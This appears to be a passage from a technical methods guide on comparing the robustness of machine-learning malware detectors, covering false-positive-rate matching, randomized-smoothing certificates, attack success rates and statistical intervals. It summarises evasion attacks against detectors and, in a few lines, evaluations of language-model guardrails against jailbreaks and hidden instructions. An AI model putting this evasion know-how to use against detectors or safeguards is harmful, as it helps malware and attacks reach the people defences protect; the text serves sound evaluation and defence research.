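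The same calculation gives approximate figures for other settings. All the rows use a 50% vote threshold. The misses for the unsmoothed model and 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2 are reported values, and the rest are estimates.

| Dataset | Deletion | Accuracy | Missed malware | Median radius, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | 1.8% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | about 3% | 68 |
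| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 25–32% | 688 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | about 1.7% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 14–15% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 24–26% | 68 |

Accuracy is even harder to interpret when the FPRs differ. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, also smoothed MalConv, but with random noise instead of deletions. The share of malware missed nearly quadrupled, from 0.74% to 2.89%, but accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 98.70% to 98.33%, and they concluded that robustness had not reduced accuracy.

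However, their precision figures imply that the FPR also fell, from about 1.8% to 0.5%. The smoothed model ran at a stricter setting, so smoothing may not have caused all the extra misses. Its vote threshold was fixed at a simple majority, but the researchers could have matched the FPRs by moving the base threshold.

### Counting abstentions

RS-Del rarely abstains, but its false alarms are also rare, so counting abstentions as alarms could noticeably raise the FPR. At 99.5% deletion and a 50% vote threshold, the detector abstained on 0.2% of the Sleipnir2 test files, or about 28, and raised about 35 false alarms. Huang and colleagues report abstentions for benign and malicious files together. If all 28 were benign and an operator treated them as alarms, the FPR would be 0.9% instead of 0.5%. Under the same assumptions, the FPR for VTFeed at 97% deletion could be as high as 2.3%.

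The researcher should apply the same rule to all files on which the classifier abstains, whether they are malicious or benign. If the operator lets these files through, a malicious one counts as a miss and a benign one is not a false alarm. If the operator sends them to an analyst, a malicious one counts as detected and a benign one as a false alarm. Nobody could run a detector that flags malicious abstentions and passes benign ones, because the operator doesn't know which are which.

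The cleanest option is for the deployed detector to classify every file by the vote alone and never abstain. A malicious file whose vote is too close to certify then counts towards the ordinary TPR if the detector flags it, but not towards the certified TPR.

### The number of copies and the confidence level

The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. Here are the radii for malware at 99.5% deletion:

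| Copies | Confidence | Radius at a 50% vote threshold | Radius at a 5% vote threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 92 | 343 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 125 | 494 |
| 4,000 | 99.9% | 137 | 590 |
| 4,000 | 95% | 137 | 594 |

Giri and colleagues used 50 copies. A more serious problem is that they took their radius formula from a method that adds Gaussian noise to every feature, but their own procedure sets whole groups of features to zero and adds noise to only some of the rest. The formula's proof doesn't cover this procedure, so their certified radii may not be valid.

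*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies and reported certified accuracy up to 30 percentage points below the robustness measured under attack. The paper attributes the gap to the conservative confidence limit that 200 copies give. That is probably only part of the reason, since the attacks were designed against a different model and might have been weak.

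Huang and colleagues chose 95% confidence for each file. Each lower limit then has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so as many as 345 of the 6,905 malicious files could have radii based on an overestimated vote. At 99.9%, that number is 7. With 4,000 copies, the stricter level reduces the radii in the table by at most a few bytes, so there is little reason to accept 95%. Any two smoothed detectors in a comparison should at least use the same confidence level.

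Pfrommer and colleagues used a 99.9% confidence level for the smoothing methods in their comparison. To save time, they ran 10,000 noisy copies of each input and calculated the confidence limits as though 100,000 copies had given the same vote shares. This is generous to those methods and reasonable for estimating what they could achieve, but the resulting radii aren't guaranteed because they rely on copies that were never run.

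Another way to save time is to give up the guarantee for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a faster substitute for a certificate, calibrated against real certificates so that its average rate of false approvals stays below a limit. An approved file has no proof of its own, so the share of malware approved this way shouldn't appear in the same column as a certified TPR.

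### Measuring the FPR on the deployed vote

The plain vote and the certified decision can disagree about the same file. At a 5% vote threshold, a plain vote over 4,000 copies flags a file with 200 malware votes. The certified decision needs about 224 votes, or 5.6%, for the 95% lower confidence limit to reach 5%. A benign file with 210 votes is therefore a false alarm under the plain vote but an abstention under the certified decision.

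If an operator will use the plain vote, an FPR measured on certified decisions is too low. The researcher should therefore measure both the FPR and the ordinary TPR on the plain vote, with the same number of copies as the operator, and use the certificates only to calculate the certified TPR.

The certificate covers the true vote share, not the result of one sampled vote. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a smoothed classifier will eventually misclassify an altered input inside its certified radius if someone tests that input often enough. In the worst case, an attack at the edge of the radius leaves the true vote share exactly at the threshold. A vote over 1,000 copies would then miss the file about half the time.

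A researcher can close most of this gap by calculating the radius for a slightly higher required share. For a 1,000-copy vote to succeed at least 99% of the time, the true share must stay above about 53.7% with a 50% vote threshold, or 6.85% with a 5% threshold. This lowers the limit from 138 to 124 bytes at the 50% threshold and from 597 to 534 bytes at the 5% threshold.

### Reporting certified TPR

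The median radius is a poor way to compare detectors. At a 50% vote threshold, RS-Del's medians were almost always at the limit set by the deletion rate. With 99% deletion, for instance, the median was 68 bytes on both datasets, although the detector missed about 3% of the malware on one and about a quarter on the other.

Certified accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly with a certificate. It combines malware and benign files, so it doesn't determine the certified TPR. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. The certified TPR could then be anywhere from about 82%, if every correctly classified benign file had a certificate, to about 93%, the ordinary TPR. At the low end, about 18% of malware would lack a certified detection, more than twice the 7% at the high end.

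The certified TPR at a stated radius and FPR avoids both problems because it counts misses and uncertified detections as failures, and benign certificates can't raise it. The researcher should choose a few radii in advance, such as 0, 128 and 500 bytes, and report the certified TPR at each, along with the deletion rate, both thresholds, the number of copies and the confidence level. Huang and colleagues plot certified TPR curves for several vote thresholds at the same FPR, which is the right form for this comparison.

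The radius also needs a unit. One version of RS-Del deletes whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At 99.5% deletion, this version also had a median radius of 137, but measured in instructions, each of which can contain several bytes.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko et al., 2025) extends the method to deletion rates that depend on an input's length, because long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words without changing class. The paper tests this on text and uses no adjustable vote thresholds. If someone applied the idea to malware, a single base threshold might give short and long files quite different FPRs, so it would be worth reporting the FPR for each range of lengths.

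### Certificates without sampling

Calibration is much simpler for a deterministic certificate, such as the one for Pfrommer and colleagues' convex classifiers. The classifier uses no copies of the input, so it never abstains and always gives the same answer for a given input. As before, its certified radius is the distance between the score and the threshold, divided by the steepness L.

Suppose two malicious files both score 4 above the threshold, with L equal to 0.02 per byte for one and 0.1 for the other. Their radii are 200 and 40 bytes. If the researcher must raise the threshold by 1 to reach the target FPR, the radii fall to 150 and 30 bytes.

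In a smoothed detector, the effect of moving the base threshold depends on how each file's copy scores are distributed. If the threshold is raised, a malicious file whose copies all score above both the old and new values keeps its full radius. If a tenth of another file's copies score between the two values and the rest score above both, its vote share drops from 100% to 90%, and at a 5% vote threshold its radius falls from 597 to 378 bytes. A researcher can calculate the change from saved copy scores, but there is no single formula for it.

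The deterministic formula also gives the certified TPR at every FPR from two numbers per malicious file. An attack of size r can lower a file's score g by at most r × L, so the score after the attack is at least g − rL. Plotting an ROC curve with these lowered scores for the malware and the original scores for the benign files shows the certified TPR at radius r for every threshold.

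## Attacking every model at its fixed threshold

A standard model usually has no certificate, so the only way to compare its robustness with a robust model's is to attack both. The comparison is fair only if both thresholds stay fixed once the attacks begin.

### The order of work

1. Set each model's threshold on clean benign data, with the same target FPR for all.
2. Freeze the threshold and everything else that affects the decision, such as the number of copies in a smoothed detector's vote.
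3. Measure the realised FPR and the TPR on unaltered test files.
4. Attack each model directly at its own threshold. Give the attacker the same knowledge of each model, the same permitted changes and the same number of attempts.
5. Count the attacked files that the deployed detector would still flag.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains why the threshold is fixed before the attack. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, so it has to start from the complete defence. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to the final measurement on test data.

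Step 5 can go wrong if the detector gets information it wouldn't have in real use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes this problem in tests of a guardrail, an added safety filter for a language model. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four tests or none, depending on which text it received, and a stronger attack wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

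### What happens if the threshold moves afterwards

At a 1% FPR, the hypothetical Model A detects 57% of malware before the attack and 20% after it. Lowering the threshold until the TPR returned to 57% would raise the FPR to about 9%.

Even a tiny change to the threshold after an attack can make the attack seem to have failed. Many attacks stop as soon as a file's score drops below the threshold, which leaves the altered files just under it. Suppose the researcher then lowers Model A's threshold from 2.33 to 2.30. The FPR rises only from 1% to 1.07%, but the detector flags nearly all of those files again, and its TPR under attack appears to be 58%. If the researcher repeats the attack at 2.30, the TPR is 21%, because the attack no longer stops at scores just under 2.33.

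Attacks that always use their full budget don't have this problem. Li and colleagues could score the same PGD-altered inputs at three thresholds, because PGD pushes the score as far as it can whatever the threshold is. MalGuise stops once a file evades the classifier, so when Li and colleagues used it to make training data, they ran it separately at each threshold.

### What attack success rate leaves out

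Attack success rate ignores malware that the detector already missed, so a detector that catches very little can have a very low rate. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an extreme example from Android malware detection: DeepDrebin+, a neural network built so that adding content to an app can never lower the app's malware score. None of the paper's five attacks, which only add content, evaded it. But its F1 score on unaltered apps was 13%. Malware made up 9.5% of the test apps, so a detector that flagged every app would have scored about 17%.

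The ordinary version of the network had an F1 score of 37.5%, and the strongest attack evaded it every time. The researchers' own detector, MalSets, had an attack success rate of zero and an F1 score of 38.4%. Attack success rates alone would not distinguish MalSets from DeepDrebin+.

The conversion to TPR under attack is

TPR under attack = TPR × (1 − attack success rate).

It assumes that files the detector already missed stay missed, which is reasonable because the attacker can submit those unaltered. The TPR and the success rate must also come from the same files, threshold and decision rule.

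The formula works only if the success rate is calculated over the detected files. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) instead divides the number of successful attacks by all the files submitted. The earlier detector caught 90 of 100 files, and 30 of those 90 evaded it after the attack, so the success rate is 33% over the detected files but 30% over all files. Putting 30% into the formula would give a TPR under attack of 63% instead of the correct 60%.

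### RS-Del's attack results

Huang and colleagues attacked the standard MalConv detector and a smoothed one with 97% deletion, both set for a 0.5% FPR, with 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. Each attack could run for up to 200 steps, with no limit on how much of the file it changed. The researchers ran it five times per file and counted a success if any run evaded detection. These are the success rates, with the median size of the change measured on Sleipnir2:

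| Attack | Access | Median change | Sleipnir2, standard | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, standard | VTFeed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | White-box | 17 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack | White-box | 35 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| HDOS | Black-box | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HField | Black-box | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Disp | Black-box | 17 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
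| GAMMA | Black-box | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

The smoothed model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Three of the eight wins are very weak evidence, because in each of them four or fewer attacked files evaded the standard model.

White-box Disp on Sleipnir2 is an approximate example of the conversion. The standard model's TPR on the test set was 98.2%, and the smoothed model's was about 95%, estimated from its accuracy of 97.4%.

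- Standard: 98.2% × (1 − 0.738) ≈ 26%
- Smoothed: 95% × (1 − 0.567) ≈ 41%

For Slack, the same calculation gives 41% for the standard model and 14% for the smoothed one. These figures are approximate because the clean rates and the attack results were measured on different sets of files, at different thresholds and with different numbers of copies.

A conversion for VTFeed would be less reliable. The smoothed model missed about 15% of the malware in that test set. But one of the published attack success rates against it, for files altered to fool the standard model, is 1.01%, which fits 1 file in 99. The model must therefore have detected nearly all of the 100 or so files in the attack sample. Those files were probably easier to detect than the test set.

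### How much 100 or 500 files can show

Attacks are slow, so samples are often small. The exact binomial method gives these 95% intervals for an attack success rate:

| Observed success rate | 100 detected files | 500 detected files |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.6% | 0–0.7% |
| 10% | 4.9–17.6% | 7.5–13.0% |
| 50% | 39.8–60.2% | 45.5–54.5% |
| 90% | 82.4–95.1% | 87.0–92.5% |

If an attack succeeds about half the time, its success rates against two models must differ by about 14 percentage points on 100 files, or 6 points on 500, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. A smaller difference can be significant if the attack tends to succeed on the same files for both models.

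The number of detected files can be much smaller than the number collected. Li and colleagues' common set of malware contained between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and FPR. If 3 of 54 files evade detection, the attack's success rate is 5.6%, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%.

The reversals in Huang and colleagues' results are too large to be explained by the choice of files. For Slack, the intervals on Sleipnir2 are about 53–62% for the standard model and 82–88% for the smoothed one, while on VTFeed they are about 90–99% for the standard model and 34–54% for the smoothed one. GAMMA's results also reversed, but in the other direction. The researchers suggest that both attacks change a file so much that they overwhelm the signs of malware. That may explain why the attacks are strong, but not why the order depends on the dataset. Chance differences in training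 could be part of the reason, since the results seem to come from one trained model of each kind per dataset.

### Reusing one set of attacked files

Huang and colleagues also tested the smoothed model on files that the attacks had altered to fool the standard model. The table compares its success rates with those of direct attacks:

| Attack | Dataset | Files aimed at the smoothed model | Files aimed at the standard model |
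|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Disp | Sleipnir2 | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| White-box Disp | VTFeed | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack | Sleipnir2 | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Slack | VTFeed | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| GAMMA | Sleipnir2 | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| GAMMA | VTFeed | 100% | 100% |

When each model was attacked directly, the smoothed model did worse than the standard one. If a researcher had instead made one set of Slack files against the standard model on Sleipnir2 and tested both models on it, the attack would have succeeded 57.9% of the time against the standard model and 2.9% against the smoothed one, making smoothing look much more robust.

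GAMMA is an exception. On Sleipnir2, files altered to fool the standard model got past the smoothed model far more often than files altered by attacking the smoothed model directly. The direct attack evidently missed many changes that would have worked. An attacker with a similar standard model to practise on could get at least 99.6% of the detected files past the smoothed model, so the smoothed model's 45-point advantage in the direct test disappears. An attacker free to choose among all these attacks could get at least 96% of detected files past either model on either dataset. The smoothed model therefore has an advantage only against attackers limited to certain kinds of change.

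Giri and colleagues used a single program-rewriting tool, PyMetaEngine, to alter their test files, then ran the classifiers on the altered versions. This is a reasonable test of how well the classifiers cope with that tool, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps rewriting a file until a particular classifier passes it.

### Equal access and equal budgets

The same attack can give attackers a better chance against some models than others. Herzog and colleagues allowed up to 100 additions of benign code per app against every detector, but some detectors use only 10,000 features chosen in training, so many additions produce identical inputs for them. For the four attacks that assume some knowledge of the features, the researchers removed these duplicates, which left 3,143 distinct additions for those detectors and 7,694 for their own models, which use every feature. They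 also adapted the white-box attack to their own design, which matters because developers have little incentive to attack their own model well.

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) similarly tunes each attack's settings to each defence and reports the success rate for a stated maximum number of changed features.

Testing the models with a single attack budget, the maximum change an attack may make to an input, may not be enough. Li and colleagues trained one detector against small PGD changes, and attacks of that size succeeded 2–5% of the time on average. When the permitted change was four times as large, attacks on the same detector succeeded 70% of the time at a 2% FPR. These larger attacks succeeded 9% of the time against a detector trained for them.

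Giving the attacker equal computing time on each model is a poor way to make the comparison fair, because some models are slower to attack without being any safer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that evaluators shouldn't artificially restrict the attacker's computing budget. The comparison can still be fair if "equal budget" means the same permitted changes and the same access to the detector. Within those limits, the researcher should run the search on each model until more computing stops improving the attack.

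### Standards for testing with attacks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the checklist that many later evaluations follow. It assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, and it asks researchers to report performance without attacks too. If a model can refuse to classify an input, they should also draw an ROC curve for the refusals. Several of the checks are meant to catch attacks that are too weak:

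| Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Larger permitted changes never lower the success rate | The attack is faulty |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
| White-box attacks do better than black-box or transferred ones | The white-box attack is missing weaknesses |
| The attack works once the model's random choices are fixed | If it fails, the attack itself needs repair |

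The GAMMA result fails a check similar to the third, because the transferred files did better than a direct attack. Huang and colleagues report results for only one limit on the number of steps, so readers can't apply the second check.

It also helps to try the attack on a model with a known weakness. MalGuise had a low success rate against Li and colleagues' undefended detector, which could have meant that they were running it incorrectly. To check, they tried it on a published version of MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time, in line with earlier results.

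Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as a successful evasion if any of the attacks works on it. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could still pass every item.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated part of this work for image classifiers. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a success if any of them works. For all but one of 49 models without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

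These corrections changed rankings. One model had a reported accuracy under attack of 66.9% and another had 62.5%, but under AutoAttack the first fell to 26.9% and the second only to 59.5%. A comparison based on each paper's own attacks would have picked the wrong model. Using several attacks also mattered, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks had no effect on a model with 79.3% accuracy, while another cut its accuracy to 20.4%.

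Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows why more is necessary. Tramèr and colleagues substantially weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

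### What recent evaluations require

The main requirements haven't changed much. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on the 2019 checklist and AutoAttack to test image classifiers. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* calls for strong attacks adapted to each defence, and says a comprehensive evaluation should also include human attackers. It finds that most defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions aren't tested this way.

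*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes closer to the standard. Its attackers know the defence they face in every case but one, and the paper identifies the exception, a defence that would have taken too many resources to attack this way. The same rule makes sense for comparisons. If a researcher can attack the standard model directly but not the robust one, readers need to know that the robust model had an easier test.

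Evaluation practice is still uneven. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) cites reviews that found evaluations using weak attackers, conveniently chosen threat models and attacks not adapted to the defence. It adds that an attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold up against everything. A comparison between two models can avoid some of these problems by limiting its claim to a stated FPR and a stated set of changes.

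### Random votes and repeated attempts

Each time an attacker resubmits a file to a smoothed detector, the random vote has another chance to miss it, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the detector flags a file with probability p each time, it flags all N submissions with probability p^N. A detector that flags a file 99% of the time would flag all of 100 submissions only 37% of the time.

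The number of copies in the vote matters here. Suppose the base model flags 52% of an attacked file's copies in the long run, and the vote threshold is 50%:

| Copies per vote | Chance of evading one vote | Chance of evading at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 40% |

Huang and colleagues tested their attacks against votes over only 100 copies, so some attacks may have succeeded on files that a 1,000-copy vote would usually catch. Researchers can check this by retesting each successful file with new votes over as many copies as the deployed classifier uses.

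Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, so that the detector alters its copies in the same way every time and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a file. In their test on CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary smoothing was less robust than the fixed-seed version against repeated attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. Under PGD, the two were about equally robust once each vote used around five copies. Fixing the noise can reduce robustness, though. For DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it, accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between three patterns restored it to 88%. A developer who fixes the seed has to set the threshold from votes with that seed.

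Repeated attempts also matter for a standard model, because many attacks make random choices in their search. Huang and colleagues' best-of-five rule applies to both models, which is fair, but its results aren't comparable with success rates from a single run. Croce and Hein, for example, average over five runs when a model is random, which estimates the result of one attempt.

A single-run success rate doesn't determine the best-of-five rate. If one run succeeds on 20% of files, the best-of-five rate depends on how the successes are spread:

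- If every file has a 20% chance on each run, five runs succeed on 67% of files.
- If a fifth of the files always evade and the rest never do, the rate stays at 20%.
- If the chances vary between files according to a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution, which puts most files near 0 or 1, the rate is 39%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution in this way to a few attempts per prompt, then predicts the success rate for many more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a prompt as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. That rule would be too lenient on a malware detector, since malware authors can usually try again and need only one version to get through. For detectors, it's best to report the success rate for one attempt and for a stated larger number of attempts,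 which should be the same for every model.

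## Putting certificates and attack results in one comparison

Take one detector, one threshold and one threat model, such as edits to at most 128 bytes. A researcher would like to know the TPR under the worst attack that this threat model allows. Nobody can measure that directly, but certificates and attacks limit it from opposite sides:

certified TPR ≤ TPR under the worst attack ≤ TPR under the best attack found.

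The first inequality holds because no allowed attack can make a certified file evade detection. The second holds because the worst attack reduces detection at least as much as any attack anyone has tried.

### A range for each model

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 malicious files and has certificates for 60 of them. The strongest attack found so far hides 15 of the other 30, so the TPR under the strongest possible attack is between 60% and 75%. A stronger attack might lower the top of this range, and a tighter proof might raise the bottom. A standard model normally has no certificates, so its range starts at 0%.

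Comparing the two kinds of result can also expose errors. If an attack within the allowed size makes the detector miss a certified file, there is probably a mistake in the proof or the code. Smoothed detectors are a partial exception, since their certificates hold only with high probability and a sampled vote can be wrong by chance.

The ranges of two models can relate in three ways:

| Ranges | Model A | Model B | Conclusion |
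|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 60–75% | 0–40% | A detects more under the worst attack |
| Overlapping | 60–75% | 45–70% | Undecided, though both limits favour A |
| Nested | 60–75% | 0–90% | Undecided, and the two limits favour different models |

Comparing a certified model with a standard one often produces nested ranges. The most useful next step is to run a stronger attack on B, because bringing B below 60% would separate the ranges.

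The nested case also shows why A's certified 60% can't be ranked against B's 90% under attack. A's true TPR is at least 60% and B's is at most 90%, so A's might be 75% and B's 5%. A certificate and an attack result can show that the certified classifier is better only when its certified TPR is higher than the other's TPR under attack, because the two ranges then don't overlap.

Comparing two certified TPRs shows which model has the stronger guarantee, but not which is more robust. All these limits are estimated from a sample of files, so a small gap between ranges that don't overlap still needs a confidence interval.

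### What has to match

A table that combines certificates and attacks needs the same FPR for every model, the same test files and the same allowed changes. The certificate and the attack must also apply to the same version of each model, with the same thresholds and smoothing settings.

A certificate for changes of up to 128 bytes also covers every smaller change, while a successful attack that changes 50 bytes is also a failure under every limit above 50. The two results therefore bound robustness at the same size limit only if the attack changes no more bytes than the certificate covers.

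*RS-Del* fails this test because Huang and colleagues attacked the version with 97% deletion, while their main certificates come from the version with 99.5% deletion. The attacked version can certify a radius of at most 22 bytes at its vote threshold, whereas the 99.5% version has a median certified radius of 137 bytes.

| Attack | Median change | Within 22 bytes (attacked model) | Within 137 bytes (main certificates) |
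|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | yes | yes |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | no | yes |
| Disp | 17 KB | no | no |
| Slack | 35 KB | no | no |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | no | no |

The paper says that both header attacks, HField and HDOS, tend to fall within its certificates, but for the model the researchers attacked, this is true only of HField.

Even the HField attack doesn't show which model is more robust. On Sleipnir2, the standard model's TPR was still about 97.6% under HField, while the smoothed model's was only about 95% before any attack. The standard model's TPR under attack could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 97.6%, which contains the smoothed model's whole range.

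The researchers could have avoided the mismatch by attacking the 99.5% model and counting only evasions that changed at most 128 bytes. Some gap between the certificate and the attack results would probably remain, because the certificate also covers edits that would break the program. Huang and colleagues accept this because it is hard to specify which programs behave identically. The range is still valid for an attacker who needs working malware, but its lower end may be too low.

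### Substitutions, insertions and deletions

Certificates can also differ in the kind of change they cover. Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with RS-Abn, an older smoothing method that they adapted to malware. RS-Abn masks bytes instead of deleting them, and its certificates cover only substitutions, which overwrite bytes without moving the others. An RS-Del certificate for r edits of any kind also covers r substitutions, so one table can compare both methods on substitutions. RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius when it deleted the same share of bytes that RS-Abn masked.

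The reverse implication doesn't hold. A substitution certificate doesn't cover inserting even one byte at the start of a file, because the insertion moves every later byte.

A narrower threat model can also produce a much larger radius for the same file. Suppose all 4,000 copies of a file vote for malware at a 99.5% deletion rate. The certified radius against all edits is 137 bytes, but the same proof gives 1,297 bytes against an attacker who can only delete. (The paper lists this formula under insertions, because it counts the edits from the altered file back to the original.) The second radius is larger because the attacker is more limited, so it doesn't mean the detector is nine times as robust.

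Nandi and colleagues tried to cover two threat models at once for images by combining a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise and one smoothed with uniform noise. If both predict the same class, the combined classifier takes the larger of their two certified radii for each way of measuring an attack's size. Otherwise it abstains. Combining them raised the average radius for one measure from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the other at 0.742.

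An attack inside the larger radius can fall outside the smaller one and make the two classifiers disagree. The combined classifier then abstains, so the certificate rules out a wrong class but not an abstention. In a malware detector, such a certificate would count towards the certified TPR only if the operator treated abstentions as alarms.

### Contiguous patches

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) certifies a malware detector against changes to one contiguous stretch of a file, called a patch. It divides a 2 MB input into equal windows, runs MalConv on each and takes a majority vote, counting ties as malware. A patch no longer than one window can touch at most two windows, so it can change at most two votes. With eight windows, a malicious file is certified against such a patch if at least six votes are for malware. The certificate is exact because DRSM uses no random sampling.

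The main results compare models at two affected windows. But windows are smaller when there are more of them, so each model faces a different patch size. The detailed results make it possible to compare all the models at 240 KB:

| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy, two windows affected | Certified accuracy, 240 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
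| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

At the same patch size, the eight-window model moves from fifth place to second. It trails the 24-window model by four points instead of thirteen, and it is much more accurate on unaltered files.

A DRSM certificate also covers some changes outside a single patch. If changing two votes can't change the verdict, neither can substitutions anywhere within any two windows, so the guarantee includes any two overwritten bytes, however far apart. Saha and colleagues' threat model also includes adding bytes. The proof works for overwriting bytes and for adding them at the end of a file, but bytes inserted in the middle push later ones into different windows and can change many votes.

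DRSM comes close to showing separate TPR ranges for the two models under attack. An attack that appends bytes to the end of a file succeeded 82.5% of the time against ordinary MalConv, leaving a TPR of at most 17.5%. The eight-window model would be provably more robust to that kind of attack if its certified TPR were above 17.5% at the same FPR and for patches as long as the appended bytes. The reported 40.9% doesn't establish this because it is certified accuracy on a test set that is about half benign, so the certified TPR could be anywhere from 0% to 82%.

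The paper doesn't match the models' FPRs either. This could matter a lot on these files, because a MalConv model trained on older data wrongly flagged 12.2% of the new benign collection.

Saha and colleagues sort their nine attacks by how well they fit the patch threat model, which is good practice. Disp doesn't fit it well because it moves code around the whole file, so its results belong in a separate column. Disp succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv and between 1% and 42% of the time against the DRSM models. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks aren't confined to one patch. DRSM's results against Disp are encouraging on that point, but attack results don't guarantee robustness.

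### Features that an attacker can only increase

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, reject any limit on the size of an attacker's changes. A changed logo in a fraudulent email must still look genuine, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so an attacker can change as many as necessary provided the program still works.

Their threat model is instead a list of allowed transformations, each of which the attacker can use any number of times. The proof needs two conditions:

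1. No allowed transformation can lower any of the features that the detector measures.
2. Raising a feature can never lower the detector's score.

An attack then cannot lower the score, so a flagged file stays flagged. The certified TPR therefore equals the ordinary TPR at every threshold, and the model's range is a single point.

The researchers chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in a program. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker has the source code or finds another way to reduce one of these features. The guarantee also made detection much worse. The area under the ROC curve was 76.2% for decision trees that met the second condition, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees with the same features. The ordinary trees had no proven guarantee but withstood all eight attacks on 99% of the malware tested. Without results at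 the same low FPR, it's unclear how much more malware an operator would miss by choosing the trees with the guarantee.

The paper's other detector, ERDALT, learns from examples which changes attackers make and combines features so that those changes can't lower its score. For instance, an attacker might replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, which lowers one function's count and raises the other's but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT withstood the attacks on 96% of malware, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network, and had a slightly larger area under the curve (93.0% against 91.6%). Attackers may use changes that were missing from the examples, so the researchers don't call ERDALT certified, and its results belong with the attack results.

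These are the main implications between the malware certificates:

| Certificate against | Also covers | Doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Up to r edits of any kind | r substitutions, or one patch of r bytes | Longer patches |
| Up to r substitutions | Overwriting one patch of r bytes | Inserting or deleting a single byte |
| A patch touching two DRSM windows | Any substitutions within two windows | Insertions in the middle of a file |
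| Any number of feature-raising changes | Any smaller number of them | A change that lowers a feature |

### What an average radius hides

Many papers on smoothed image classifiers summarize all their certificates by the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier always predicting the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each image.

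They also show that the ranking can depend on the number of copies. Their example has two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the first class, while the other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image.

| Copies per image | Average radius, always predicts one class | Average radius, 90% of votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
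| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and with more than 200 copies the useless classifier always wins.

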